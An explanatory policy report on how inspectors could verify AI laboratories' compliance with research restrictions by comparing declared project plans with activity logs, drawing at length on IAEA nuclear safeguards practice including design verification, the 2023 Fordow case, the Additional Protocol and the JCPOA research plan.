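# Checking Declared AI Research Plans Against Activity Logs

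## What is declared, what is logged and what is compared

Advance declaration is a proposed way to check whether AI laboratories obey an agreement that forbids some kinds of AI research. Before starting each research project, a laboratory would state what the project will do. Inspectors would later compare that statement with records of what the laboratory's staff, computers and AI systems did. The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors compare a plant with its declared design. Declarations would help inspectors understand the purpose of the work, which is hard to tell from even detailed computer records.

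In an invented case, an inspector opens a laboratory's records for March and finds one large training run. In a training run, computers adjust a model's parameters until it performs well on a body of data. This run used a thousand AI chips for ten days, or 240,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. The job was started from an engineer's account, and much of the training data was text generated by the laboratory's own largest model.

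Engineers often train a small model on the output of a large one for commercial reasons, to get much of the same work done at a fraction of the running cost. But the laboratory may instead have been testing a new training method on a small model to save money, and may intend to use the method on its next flagship. If the agreement forbids research that advances the most capable models, it allows the cheaper product but not the experiment.

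Examining the log more closely helps only up to a point. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would be a clue, but the two projects could share their code, data and chips, and differ only in how the laboratory plans to use the result later. The laboratory might also intend both uses, since a method that makes a product cheaper to train makes a flagship model cheaper to train too. Physical measurements don't settle the matter either. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows that the current a chip draws can reveal hidden training, but the current would not reveal whether that training is permitted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) makes the same point about monitoring chips in general. Telling training from inference (the running of a finished model) might be enough to enforce a ban on all new training, but most realistic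 definitions of forbidden research would be harder to enforce that way.

### The terms

Before work starts on a research project, the laboratory files a *declared plan* that states what the project will do, what resources it will use and what it is for. The plan for the March run might describe a small model for the low-price tier of the laboratory's service, trained on the flagship's output with no more than 250,000 GPU-hours. The *inspectorate* receives these plans and checks them.

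The *activity log* is the time-stamped record of computing jobs, code changes and AI agent actions in the laboratory. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as writing and running an experiment. A *consistency check* compares the declared plan with the activity log for the same project and period.

Any difference between the plan and the logs is a *departure*, whatever its cause. Using 300,000 GPU-hours for the March run would have been a departure, as would using a dataset that the plan does not mention. A departure is a *discrepancy* unless an amendment or an accepted explanation covers it. An *amendment* is a change to the plan that the laboratory files before the changed work begins. The laboratory may also explain a departure afterwards, for example by saying that a broken network switch forced the engineers to start again, and the inspectorate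 may accept the explanation.

The distinction between a departure and a discrepancy matters because research seldom goes to plan. An inspectorate that treated every departure as cheating would soon be accusing every laboratory it dealt with. A discrepancy means that the laboratory did something it had not declared. Before calling it a violation, the inspectorate still has to find out whether the undeclared work was *restricted research*, the research that the agreement forbids.

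### What a laboratory's log contains

Large laboratories already keep most of the necessary records for their own reasons. Scheduling software tracks which job gets which chips, finance departments track who spent the computing budget, and engineers keep old versions of their code in case something breaks. An activity log would bring these records together.

| Record | What a typical entry holds | What it might show for the March run |
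|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Start and end time, launch command, success or failure | One job, ten days, completed |
| Chips | Number, type and location of the chips, how busy they were | 1,000 chips, 240,000 GPU-hours |
| Users | Account, team, budget code | An engineer in the product group |
| Code | Version in use, each change and its author | A change to the training procedure two days before the start |
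| Data | Datasets and model files read or written | Text from the flagship, one new small model |
| Agent actions | Instructions to the agent, commands it ran, files it edited | An agent ran forty short trials and chose the settings |

Nothing in the table records the purpose of the work. The budget code suggests a product and the late change to the training procedure suggests an experiment, so an inspector could argue for either. Scher would have laboratories keep more records for inspectors to request, including meeting notes, code changes, computing workloads and possibly a cryptographically signed ledger of their code. Meeting notes come closest to recording intent, but people who know an inspector may read their notes can write them with that in mind.

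The last row of the table is the newest and could become the most informative, because an agent works from written instructions and through commands that software can record, while a human researcher can think through a forbidden idea without leaving any trace in a computer. Scher also notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and normative objections when applied to AI systems than when applied to people.

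From here on, we assume the log is tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can alter or remove an entry without leaving a trace. Logs usually achieve this by giving each entry a hash (a short digital fingerprint) computed partly from the entry before it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) extends the principle to a whole data centre. In its scheme, a verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the operator must be able to show later that its declared workloads correspond to that traffic. The scheme expressly does not address whether those workloads comply with any rule.

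### Why the matter is live in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement whose single request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. A copy from late July carries 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement does not specify what the tools should be.

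The request comes from a worry about AI systems that do AI research. If each model helps to build a better one, AI could advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The policy institute IFP counted over 1,300 signatories to the statement and examined its premises. It found good evidence that the automation of AI research is advancing, but much weaker evidence about the effects. It cites an open-ended AI safety research project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent. Each side had five to seven days. IFP also cites a forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation as early as 2028.

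Some of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and the outside measurements do not all agree. The research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026, according to IFP. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic CEO Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without people but might be able to soon.

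The proposals that followed depend heavily on telling one kind of research from another. IFP would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a laboratory crossed a threshold, incentives would move its chips and staff towards serving existing models, building applications, or making further automation safer. Since the chips and staff would be the same as before, somebody would have to check that the work they do and its aim had changed.

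Anthropic has gone further and adopted a rule of this kind. Amodei called in September for slower capability improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits" on full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor. As a voluntary first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research "aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models", as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* puts it. For the law, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

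Whether the rule allows an activity depends on what the activity is "aimed at". Suppose that on the fifth day the log shows the new model rewriting part of the code that trains other models. The proposed law would permit this if the purpose is to make those models safer and forbid it if the purpose is to make the next one more capable, yet the log entry could be identical in both cases. The problem of the March run is therefore no longer confined to imagined treaties, although Anthropic's rule is for now one company's experiment, which it can revise.

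It is also unsettled who would do the checking. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than this, partly to protect their intellectual property. Public authorities are in an even weaker position. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and in China many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that have no power to inspect a company's internal logs, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

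US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new AI dialogue with China and a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. Neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from several countries including China, explores the possibilities and limits of cooperation on verification.

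### Where declared plans appear in the proposals

The literature already discusses declaring work in advance, mostly for training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would require an authority's approval before training, and three would have verifiers rerun declared workloads to check whether the declarations were true. An agreement can limit the size of a training run, but research is harder to limit this way.

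*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above about 10²². If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the March run would total roughly 3.5 × 10²³, so it would need approval and monitoring, but its size alone would not determine whether it was allowed. Inspectors would check that the run used only approved methods. This partly avoids the question of purpose, because a new method would count as evidence of restricted research whatever the laboratory wanted it for.

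The treaty also restricts research directly, and a limit on size does little to enforce this. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide. A version of the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It allows for permanent auditors in organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research".

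In a June 2026 paper, Scher builds on this treaty and examines how governments could verify its research restrictions, especially inside countries that have signed it. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence. The paper takes no position on which research an agreement should forbid. It considers three kinds of violator: a state running a covert project, perhaps in secret data centres; an established and generally law-abiding organisation, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek; and a rogue academic or poorly funded researcher, who may act from conviction and would probably make slow progress.

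Scher lists 28 mechanisms against these. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. They range from whistleblower rewards and sting operations to automated review of training code. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, and some of the others are not ready for use.

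Scher ranks twelve entries for declared organisations by an informal judgement of cost and benefit, and "Pre-registration and review of controlled research plans" is seventh. *Controlled* research is research that the treaty permits but monitors. Scher expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental restricted research, and adds that it may leave deliberate violators less room for deniability. Recordkeeping, which produces the activity logs, is a separate entry in tenth place. The consistency check compares the plans with the logs, so it only works on organisations that submit plans and open their logs. These are chiefly the established laboratories, since a secret state project would submit nothing.

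As of December 2026, checking declared research plans against activity logs is only a proposal. No known agreement requires an AI laboratory to declare its research projects in advance, and no known inspection body compares such declarations with the laboratory's logs. It remains to be tested whether advance declaration would let inspectors replace the question "what was this work for?" with the easier question "does this work match the plan?"

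## How inspectors check a nuclear plant against its declared design

Nuclear inspectors have relied on this kind of matching since the 1970s. They check that a uranium plant matches the design the government gave them, because they cannot observe what the government intends to do with the plant in ten years.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections and measurements, called safeguards, of all their nuclear material. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that requires it to describe its nuclear plants and account for the uranium and plutonium inside them.

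Inspectors compare the plant with its description through *design information verification*, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its *Safeguards Glossary* as the work its staff do on site to check the "correctness and completeness" of what the state has declared about a plant's design. A description is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it covers everything the state had to declare, so accurate drawings that leave out a basement are correct but incomplete.

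### From the first questionnaire to the last visit

The procedure starts with the *design information questionnaire*, a form that the IAEA issues in different versions for different types of plant. The plant's operator fills it in, and the national nuclear authority passes it to the IAEA. The answers cover the plant's general character, purpose, capacity and location, its layout, the route that nuclear material takes through it, and the features and procedures that the operator will use to keep track of the material. *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes the procedure from the experience of US laboratory experts, many of whom had been IAEA inspectors or had helped them.

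The next step is the *design information examination*, which is mostly desk work. Inspectors check that the state has provided everything they need to plan their inspections. They compare the state's answers with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and even magazine articles, and send questions back through the national authority. Nobody has yet confirmed that the plant matches the drawings, but inspectors can already notice if the declared equipment seems too large for the declared output.

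During the examination, inspectors also draw up the *essential equipment list*. It contains the equipment, systems and structures that the plant needs to operate and that may affect what it can do or how much nuclear material it holds. A large plant has too many parts to watch them all, so inspectors use the list to decide in advance which parts matter. They also use it as a benchmark for later changes. The list goes out of date, and in 2009 Durst and colleagues recommended that the IAEA update its lists.

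Then inspectors go and look. The table summarises the usual checks as Durst and colleagues describe them.

| Declared feature | How inspectors check it | Why they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Compare the address and map with the site, using satellite positioning and sometimes satellite images | To confirm that this is the declared plant |
| Size of the buildings | Measure them with tapes and laser instruments | To estimate how much the plant could process or store |
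| Process areas | Walk through hallways, pipe trenches, basements and upper decks | To find undeclared space for extending the process |
| Essential equipment | Count and measure vessels and pipes, or scan them with a laser | To estimate capacity and notice later changes |
| Route of the nuclear material | Follow entrances, exits, pipes and conveyors | To choose measuring points and find possible diversion routes |
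| Storage | Survey the vaults and plan seals, cameras and radiation monitors | To make undeclared removal detectable |
| Measuring instruments | Check their installation and observe their calibration | To make later measurements trustworthy |

Most of this work is ordinary building inspection, but the scale makes it hard, as the IAEA found at Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan for recovering plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors began reviewing the drawings at the operator's Tokyo office in the mid-1990s and moved to the site when construction began in 1996. Many of the buildings have up to four basement levels, so inspectors examined the excavations before the builders poured the concrete. They visited about every three months at first, then monthly once the pipes and vessels were being installed.

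Until 2002, inspectors worked with tape measures, laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads. They then had a laser scanner that could map a room to within about a millimetre. This was a great improvement, but the beam could not pass through the vessels in a crowded room, or through scaffolding and tarpaulins left by builders. Inspectors still had to compare the scans with the drawings themselves, and many lacked the engineering training to read the drawings. The scans were so detailed that the Japanese authorities and the operator made sure no inspector took the hard disk that held them back to Vienna.

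While a plant is being commissioned, inspectors review all the seals, cameras and instruments together and consider how an operator might get around them. Once the plant is operating, they periodically verify the design again, usually during the yearly check of its nuclear material. They keep the right to do so after the plant shuts down, until the IAEA has verified that the operator has decommissioned it.

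Throughout this time, the state has to keep the questionnaire up to date. According to the IAEA, the state must submit a new version whenever it plans a modification that matters for safeguards, or a significant change in the plant's design or operating practices. The declaration therefore covers how the plant runs as well as its design, and a state can breach its duty by failing to report a significant planned change in operating practices, even if it builds nothing.

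How well the check works depends on the people and tools available. In 2009 the IAEA had three of the laser scanners worldwide, one of them permanently at Rokkasho, and Durst and colleagues thought the detection of concealed pipes still needed development. The IAEA may have improved since then. But a nuclear plant is close to the best case for this method, because it is large, fixed and slow to build, and a thorough comparison still took years of skilled work.

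### When the information is due

Under the older rule, a state had to provide the design information as early as possible before it brought any nuclear material into a new plant. A government could therefore argue that it could finish most of the building before providing the information.

In 1992, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors closed this gap by calling on states with comprehensive safeguards agreements to send preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a plant, authorise its construction or modify an existing one. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook on IAEA safeguards, describes this as clarifying when the information was due under the existing agreements.

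Under the rule, a state sends an outline when it has just decided to build a plant, then adds detail through the preliminary design, construction and commissioning. It finishes with a complete questionnaire based on the plant as built. Reporting in stages allows early notice even though the most precise description is available only at the end.

Inspectors want notice this early partly because parts of a plant later become inaccessible. A reprocessing plant like Rokkasho can contain hundreds of kilometres of piping, some of it inside thick concrete walls. Inspectors can easily follow a pipe while the wall is still open, but once the concrete has set and radioactive material is flowing, they have to rely on drawings and indirect measurements.

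Inspectors also need time to plan. Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of plants where tubes carry samples of a solution to a sampling point. If the tube leads from the wrong tank, an inspector can analyse the sample perfectly and still learn nothing useful. An inspector who has verified the piping knows where the sample came from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise lists planning as one of the procedure's two benefits, along with some assurance that the design does not make violations easy to hide.

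The access problem would be milder for AI research because, if the activity log is tamper-evident, an inspector can read the entries for March in June or a year later. The planning problem would remain, because a log contains only what somebody arranged to record. An inspectorate that learned of a project after it ended might find that nobody had kept the training data or the instructions to the AI agents.

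### Fordow, January 2023

Iran's Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a well-documented case of a plant that stopped matching its declaration. Fordow enriches uranium, which means it raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter uranium-235 partly separates from the rest. Each centrifuge separates only a little, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb.

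*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, an IAEA report issued on 1 February 2023, describes how inspectors checked a design change at the Fordow plant. In November 2022, Iran submitted an updated questionnaire for two of Fordow's cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges. The cascades had previously run separately. Under the new description, they could run as a connected pair, enriching uranium from up to 5 percent to up to 60 percent. On 22 November, inspectors confirmed at the plant that the cascades were running as a connected pair. Three days later, the IAEA told Iran that it intended to inspect Fordow more often and more intensively.

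Inspectors made an unannounced visit on 16 January 2023. Later that day, Iran changed the connections between the two cascades without telling the IAEA beforehand. Inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January and found the cascades connected in a way "substantially different" from the one in the questionnaire. Iran told the IAEA about the change and its date only after inspectors had found it.

The IAEA wrote to Iran on 23 January that Iran's failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. The agency repeated an earlier reminder that Iran had to declare any change to a plant's design or way of operating before making it, and requested a new questionnaire. Iran provided one on 25 January, nine days after the change, and inspectors examined it that day and verified that Fordow matched it.

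On 21 January, as in November, Iran was feeding uranium enriched up to 5 percent into the cascades to produce uranium enriched up to 60 percent. An inspector who checked only the declared feed and product would have found nothing wrong. But Iran had changed how the centrifuges were connected, which counted as a departure because Iran also had to declare its operating modes.

The IAEA also didn't have to establish why Iran had changed the arrangement. The engineers may have wanted to try a more efficient one, or the government may have wanted practice in reconfiguring cascades quickly. Either way, Iran was required to declare the change first and didn't. The IAEA could show this with two dates and a comparison of the pipes with the questionnaire. In research-plan terms, the new arrangement was a discrepancy, and the questionnaire of 25 January came too late to count as an amendment.

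Similar reasoning applies to missing material under safeguards. Under the model agreement, the IAEA's objective is to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The IAEA can therefore find a state in non-compliance without determining its motive, as Rosenthal and colleagues explain. The Fordow finding concerned only a late declaration, not missing uranium.

A late declaration still does harm. The IAEA said that the undeclared change undermined its ability to adjust its safeguards measures at Fordow, and it was still discussing some further measures with Iran when it reported. The new questionnaire made the declaration match the plant again, but it didn't make enrichment to 60 percent less worrying, since a government can accurately declare an alarming activity.

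Fordow also shows how much physical inspection depends on timing. The undeclared arrangement was still in place when inspectors returned five days later. Suppose instead that an operator reverses a change after two days, and that inspectors arrive at random, on average once every five days. If the visits are independent of one another, the chance that at least one falls within those two days is

1 − e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.33.

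The inspectors would miss the change two times in three, unless it left some other trace. A complete activity log would do better because it would still contain an entry for the change after the engineers had undone it, though the inspectorate would have to read the right entry.

### Configuration, capability and intention

The state declares the plant's purpose in the questionnaire. The IAEA's internal manual, which Durst and colleagues quote, includes assurance that the plant suits this purpose as one of the aims of verification. Inspectors test this by examining whether the equipment, capacity and layout make sense for the declared use, and what else the plant could do.

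A plant's equipment can sometimes cast doubt on its declared purpose. If a government declares a small research plant and inspectors find vessels big enough for an industrial one, they have a reason to doubt the declaration. Enrichment plants are harder to judge, because a plant honestly declared for making reactor fuel could still produce more highly enriched uranium if the operator reconfigured it or fed the product through again. Inspectors can establish how the centrifuges are currently connected and what the plant could produce, but not what the government will want from it in the future.

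The IAEA plans its inspections by working out the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon, including the misuse of declared plants, and looking for ways to detect each step. The IAEA says this analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention to pursue any such path", so inspectors can decide where to put a camera without first deciding whether a government is trustworthy.

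They also have something to measure. For each area of a plant, the operator and the IAEA can draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory.

Because of measurement errors, the material balance is rarely exactly zero, but a large value needs an explanation. Design verification helps inspectors calculate the balance by showing them where material can enter, leave or collect. If a government's intentions change, it still has to get hold of the material, and the balance may reveal that.

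Inspectors have no such second check on the March run, because they could account for every GPU-hour and still not know what the result was for. Using a nuclear plant for a forbidden purpose usually requires a different physical act at some point, such as removing plutonium or enriching uranium further. In AI research, the forbidden act may be using a result that the laboratory obtained in a permitted way.

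Under an additional protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement, states also declare some research plans, but design information verification itself deals with plants.

### The same check on a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper published by the research organisation RAND, applies the procedure to AI. It considers how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI computing, defined as thousands of chips running for several months. The March run, which used a thousand chips for ten days, would be too small to fall under these rules.

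Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Design information verification belongs to a separate group of 15 supplementary mechanisms, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent.

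In their version, the declared object is the data centre building. Checks like the IAEA's could help ensure that it has no hidden rooms where a state could keep undeclared AI chips. Even a check that a state can evade may be useful, they argue, because the effort of evading it may expose the state to a stronger check. For instance, a hidden room needs architects and builders, any of whom might talk to an inspector.

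This is a sensible and modest use of the nuclear precedent. The procedure was made for things like a building with concrete walls and a fixed floor plan. If inspectors also counted the chips, they could calculate the most computing the building can do. A hall with 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.44 million GPU-hours in March, so the run in our example would use about 3 percent of that. If the laboratory's declared projects added up to far less than the hall had used, inspectors would know that something was missing from the declaration.

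Inspectors who checked a data centre against its blueprints would learn very little about the research done there. The piping of an enrichment cascade limits what it can produce until somebody changes the connections, which inspectors can see. But AI chips can switch from running a customer's chatbot to running a forbidden experiment with no change to the building, so a data centre could match its blueprints under either version of the March run.

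Another of the 15 mechanisms comes closer to checking the purpose of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest "sanity checks" on whether an organisation's declared activities fit its objectives and incentives. Their example is a major AI company that claims to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations, which an inspector would be right to find odd. But a laboratory's claim that the March run was work on a cheaper model would be plausible.

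## How nuclear agreements have treated declared research plans

Nuclear agreements also require states to describe some of their research, which is a closer parallel to the March run than a floor plan is. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints safeguards rules from the 1960s that contained a similar requirement. A state had to report regularly on how it had used each main nuclear plant and, as far as possible, give the plant's "programme of future work" until the next report.

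Two later agreements go further. The Additional Protocol, a model text that the IAEA's Board approved in 1997, has states describe research projects and ten-year plans. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the IAEA compare a research plan with the actual research every year.

### What states declare under the Additional Protocol

Ordinary safeguards apply to nuclear material, but engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it. Article 2.a.(i) of the Protocol requires a state to give a general description and the location of research that relates to the nuclear fuel cycle but does not involve nuclear material. This applies wherever the research takes place, as long as the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or someone carries it out on the state's behalf.

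Article 2.b.(i) covers research in which the state has no such part, such as a company's own project. The state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information, and only for research on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain dangerous wastes. Article 2.a.(x) also requires the state to declare its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research, once the appropriate authorities have approved them.

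The weaker duty for private research was a compromise. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, trace it through the records of the committee that negotiated the Protocol in 1996 and 1997. Germany pointed out that most nuclear research in its industry and universities needed no licence or registration. Japan said it could not guarantee that what private firms told it was correct. When some states proposed making the whole duty to report subject to national law, the IAEA's staff objected that a state could then neutralise the Protocol by passing a law. Mexico thought the phrase "every reasonable effort" might create loopholes, while the United Kingdom and the chairman insisted that it was a serious obligation. Many leading AI laboratories are private companies, so this weaker duty is the nearest precedent for them.

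A state also has to decide which projects to declare. The Protocol exempts basic research, along with work on subjects such as medicine, agriculture and health effects. The IAEA's advisory *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help to develop one of the listed nuclear processes. For example, a state should declare measurements of chemical reaction rates if the aim is a method for reprocessing used fuel, but need not declare similar chemistry if the aim is to recover an isotope for medical use.

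The two teams of chemists could be working at neighbouring benches, and only one would appear in the declaration. Whether the state has to declare work therefore depends on the work's purpose, which the state itself is the first to describe. An AI agreement that required plans only for projects "aimed at" more capable models would have the same weakness, because a laboratory could keep the March run out of the system by calling it product work.

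The guidelines are stricter about safety research than Amodei's proposed speed limit, which would exempt it. They call for states to declare work on the safe operation of reactors and other listed processes, because safety is part of developing the process. The nuclear rule is easier to accept because a state that declares a project may still carry it out.

### How little an entry has to contain

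According to the guidelines, a research entry should give the project's title and number, the state's connection to it, a brief description of the work, its objectives, and how far the researchers have met them. It should also name any foreign partner, and state the intended application if this is not obvious from the objectives. The IAEA asks for a project-level or programme-level description and expressly does not want details.

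The sample entries come from the imaginary state of Ruritania. One describes, in about 75 words, a study of whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could be adapted to enrich uranium. A government laboratory is doing the study with private money and will examine two commercially available laser systems. The study has just begun and should finish by the end of 2003. The entry doesn't include a budget, staff numbers or a list of experiments.

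An entry this short for the March run could be worded the same way whether the laboratory wanted a cheaper product or a test for its next flagship.

The Protocol also allows long delays in reporting. A state sends its first declarations within 180 days of the Protocol entering into force, then updates them by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year. If a project began on 2 January 2027, the state could wait until 15 May 2028 to list it as current research, more than sixteen months later. The project might have appeared earlier in the state's ten-year plan, but only if it was important enough to need official approval as part of that plan. Most research entries therefore describe work already under way, whereas an AI laboratory would file its declared plan before starting work.

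States also report changes to the IAEA after they happen. In Ruritania's first annual update, a second study in the laser project has grown to cover every suitable laser on the market and will take a year longer. A university team writing a reactor simulation has found some of the physical data it needs inadequate. Its sponsors have approved a side study, and the main project has slipped from 2003 to 2006. The IAEA presents both cases as routine updates. Neither project needed an amendment before the work changed, so a state can comply with the Protocol even when its research differs greatly from the first description.

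### Why inspectors do not check every entry

Under Article 4, the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare in this way. If research uses no nuclear material and takes place outside a nuclear site, inspectors may request access to the location only to resolve a question about the declaration's correctness and completeness, or an inconsistency in it.

The US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), an analysis of the American version of the Protocol written for the Senate, says that the IAEA usually raises a question with the state and gives it a chance to resolve it before requesting access. The IAEA may skip this step if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot let them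 into a research location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

A state can also ask for *managed access*, arrangements that protect secrets during a visit. The measures agreed for the United States include clearing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment and logging off computers. An inspector in a laser laboratory could still learn something from the size of the lasers, but logging off the computers in an AI laboratory would leave little to inspect.

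The IAEA's questions come from comparing the declarations with each other and with outside information, such as purchases and environmental samples. In another of the sample forms, Ruritania exports three copper vapour lasers to a company in Exportania, another imaginary country. If Exportania had declared no research on laser enrichment, the IAEA would have a specific reason to ask about the lasers, though they may well have an innocent use. The IAEA can therefore check other evidence against a research declaration without matching the declaration line by line with a laboratory notebook.

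States had two main reasons for limiting the checks, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. Some, perhaps most, felt that the IAEA's existing checks on nuclear material were sometimes too mechanical, with too little judgement about whether a check was needed. States also worried about intrusion, because the Protocol would open many places outside the heavily regulated nuclear industry to inspectors, and governments were not sure their constitutions allowed this.

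Japan proposed in 1996 that inspectors should have access only to resolve questions and inconsistencies. Australia, Sweden and others thought this too narrow, and the United States later argued that the IAEA needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites to make sure that no building was used for covert work. Under the committee's compromise, inspectors can choose places to visit on nuclear sites without having found anything wrong, but they need a question or an inconsistency before visiting a separate research laboratory.

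Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency before a visit. The committee refused because a state could then have blocked the visit by arguing about what was significant. But the committee never defined "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegations did not understand the difference.

During these talks, the IAEA's staff said that most of the new information would be qualitative, so they would not be checking it mechanically in any case. Even an inspectorate with unlimited access could not do much systematic checking against a 75-word description. An AI agreement that copied the Protocol's entries would have the same problem, whatever powers it gave its inspectors.

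### Iran's research plan

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016) contains the full text. Under paragraph 52 of Annex I, Iran was to include a long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Each year while the plan lasted, the IAEA was to confirm that the "nature and scope and scale" of the work were in line with it.

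This is the closest nuclear precedent for a consistency check on research, but outsiders can learn little from it. Iran did not publish the plan, as the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) noted, although the governments that had negotiated with Iran received copies. The American government gave the plan to Congress as a secret or confidential document. Without the plan, outsiders could not repeat the IAEA's comparison or judge whether the plan was precise enough for a match to mean much. Paragraph 52 also sets no method or margin of tolerance for the comparison.

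The plan's legal force was also unclear. Under paragraph 52, Iran "will abide by its voluntary commitments", but Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* describes those commitments as neither restrictive nor binding. If the IAEA had found that Iran had departed from the plan but not violated the rest of the agreement, Iran could have replied that it had broken no binding promise.

The annex itself set firmer limits. For ten years, Iran could do enrichment research with uranium on only four models of centrifuge. It could test one IR-5 machine, for example, and a cascade of up to ten IR-4 machines. It had to do all tests with uranium at a single pilot plant in Natanz, where inspectors could have daily access. Welded pipes were to mix the enriched and depleted uranium from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades back together, so that engineers could learn how well the machines worked but could not take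 away the product. An inspector who found an eleventh IR-4 in the cascade could identify a violation without knowing the purpose of the research.

The deal treated other kinds of research quite differently, as the table shows.

| Research | Rule for Iran | What an inspector could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Computer modelling of new centrifuges | Allowed, including at universities | Files, if anybody showed them |
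| Prototypes of new centrifuges | Approval needed before mechanical tests in the first ten years | A new machine |
| Uranium-metal fuel for the Tehran research reactor | Banned for ten years, then by approved plan for the next five | Small quantities of metal |
| Fast cameras and detonation systems suitable for nuclear explosives | Banned unless approved for non-nuclear purposes and monitored | The equipment |
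| Computer simulation of nuclear explosives | Banned | Files, if anybody showed them |

The approvals came from the Joint Commission, through which the parties oversaw the deal. Iranian engineers could simulate new centrifuge designs freely, but needed permission to build and test one. This was sensible, because inspectors have some chance of finding a machine but very little of finding a design that has only been simulated. AI research has no equally clear step between designing something and building it, and even a small experiment may produce the forbidden result.

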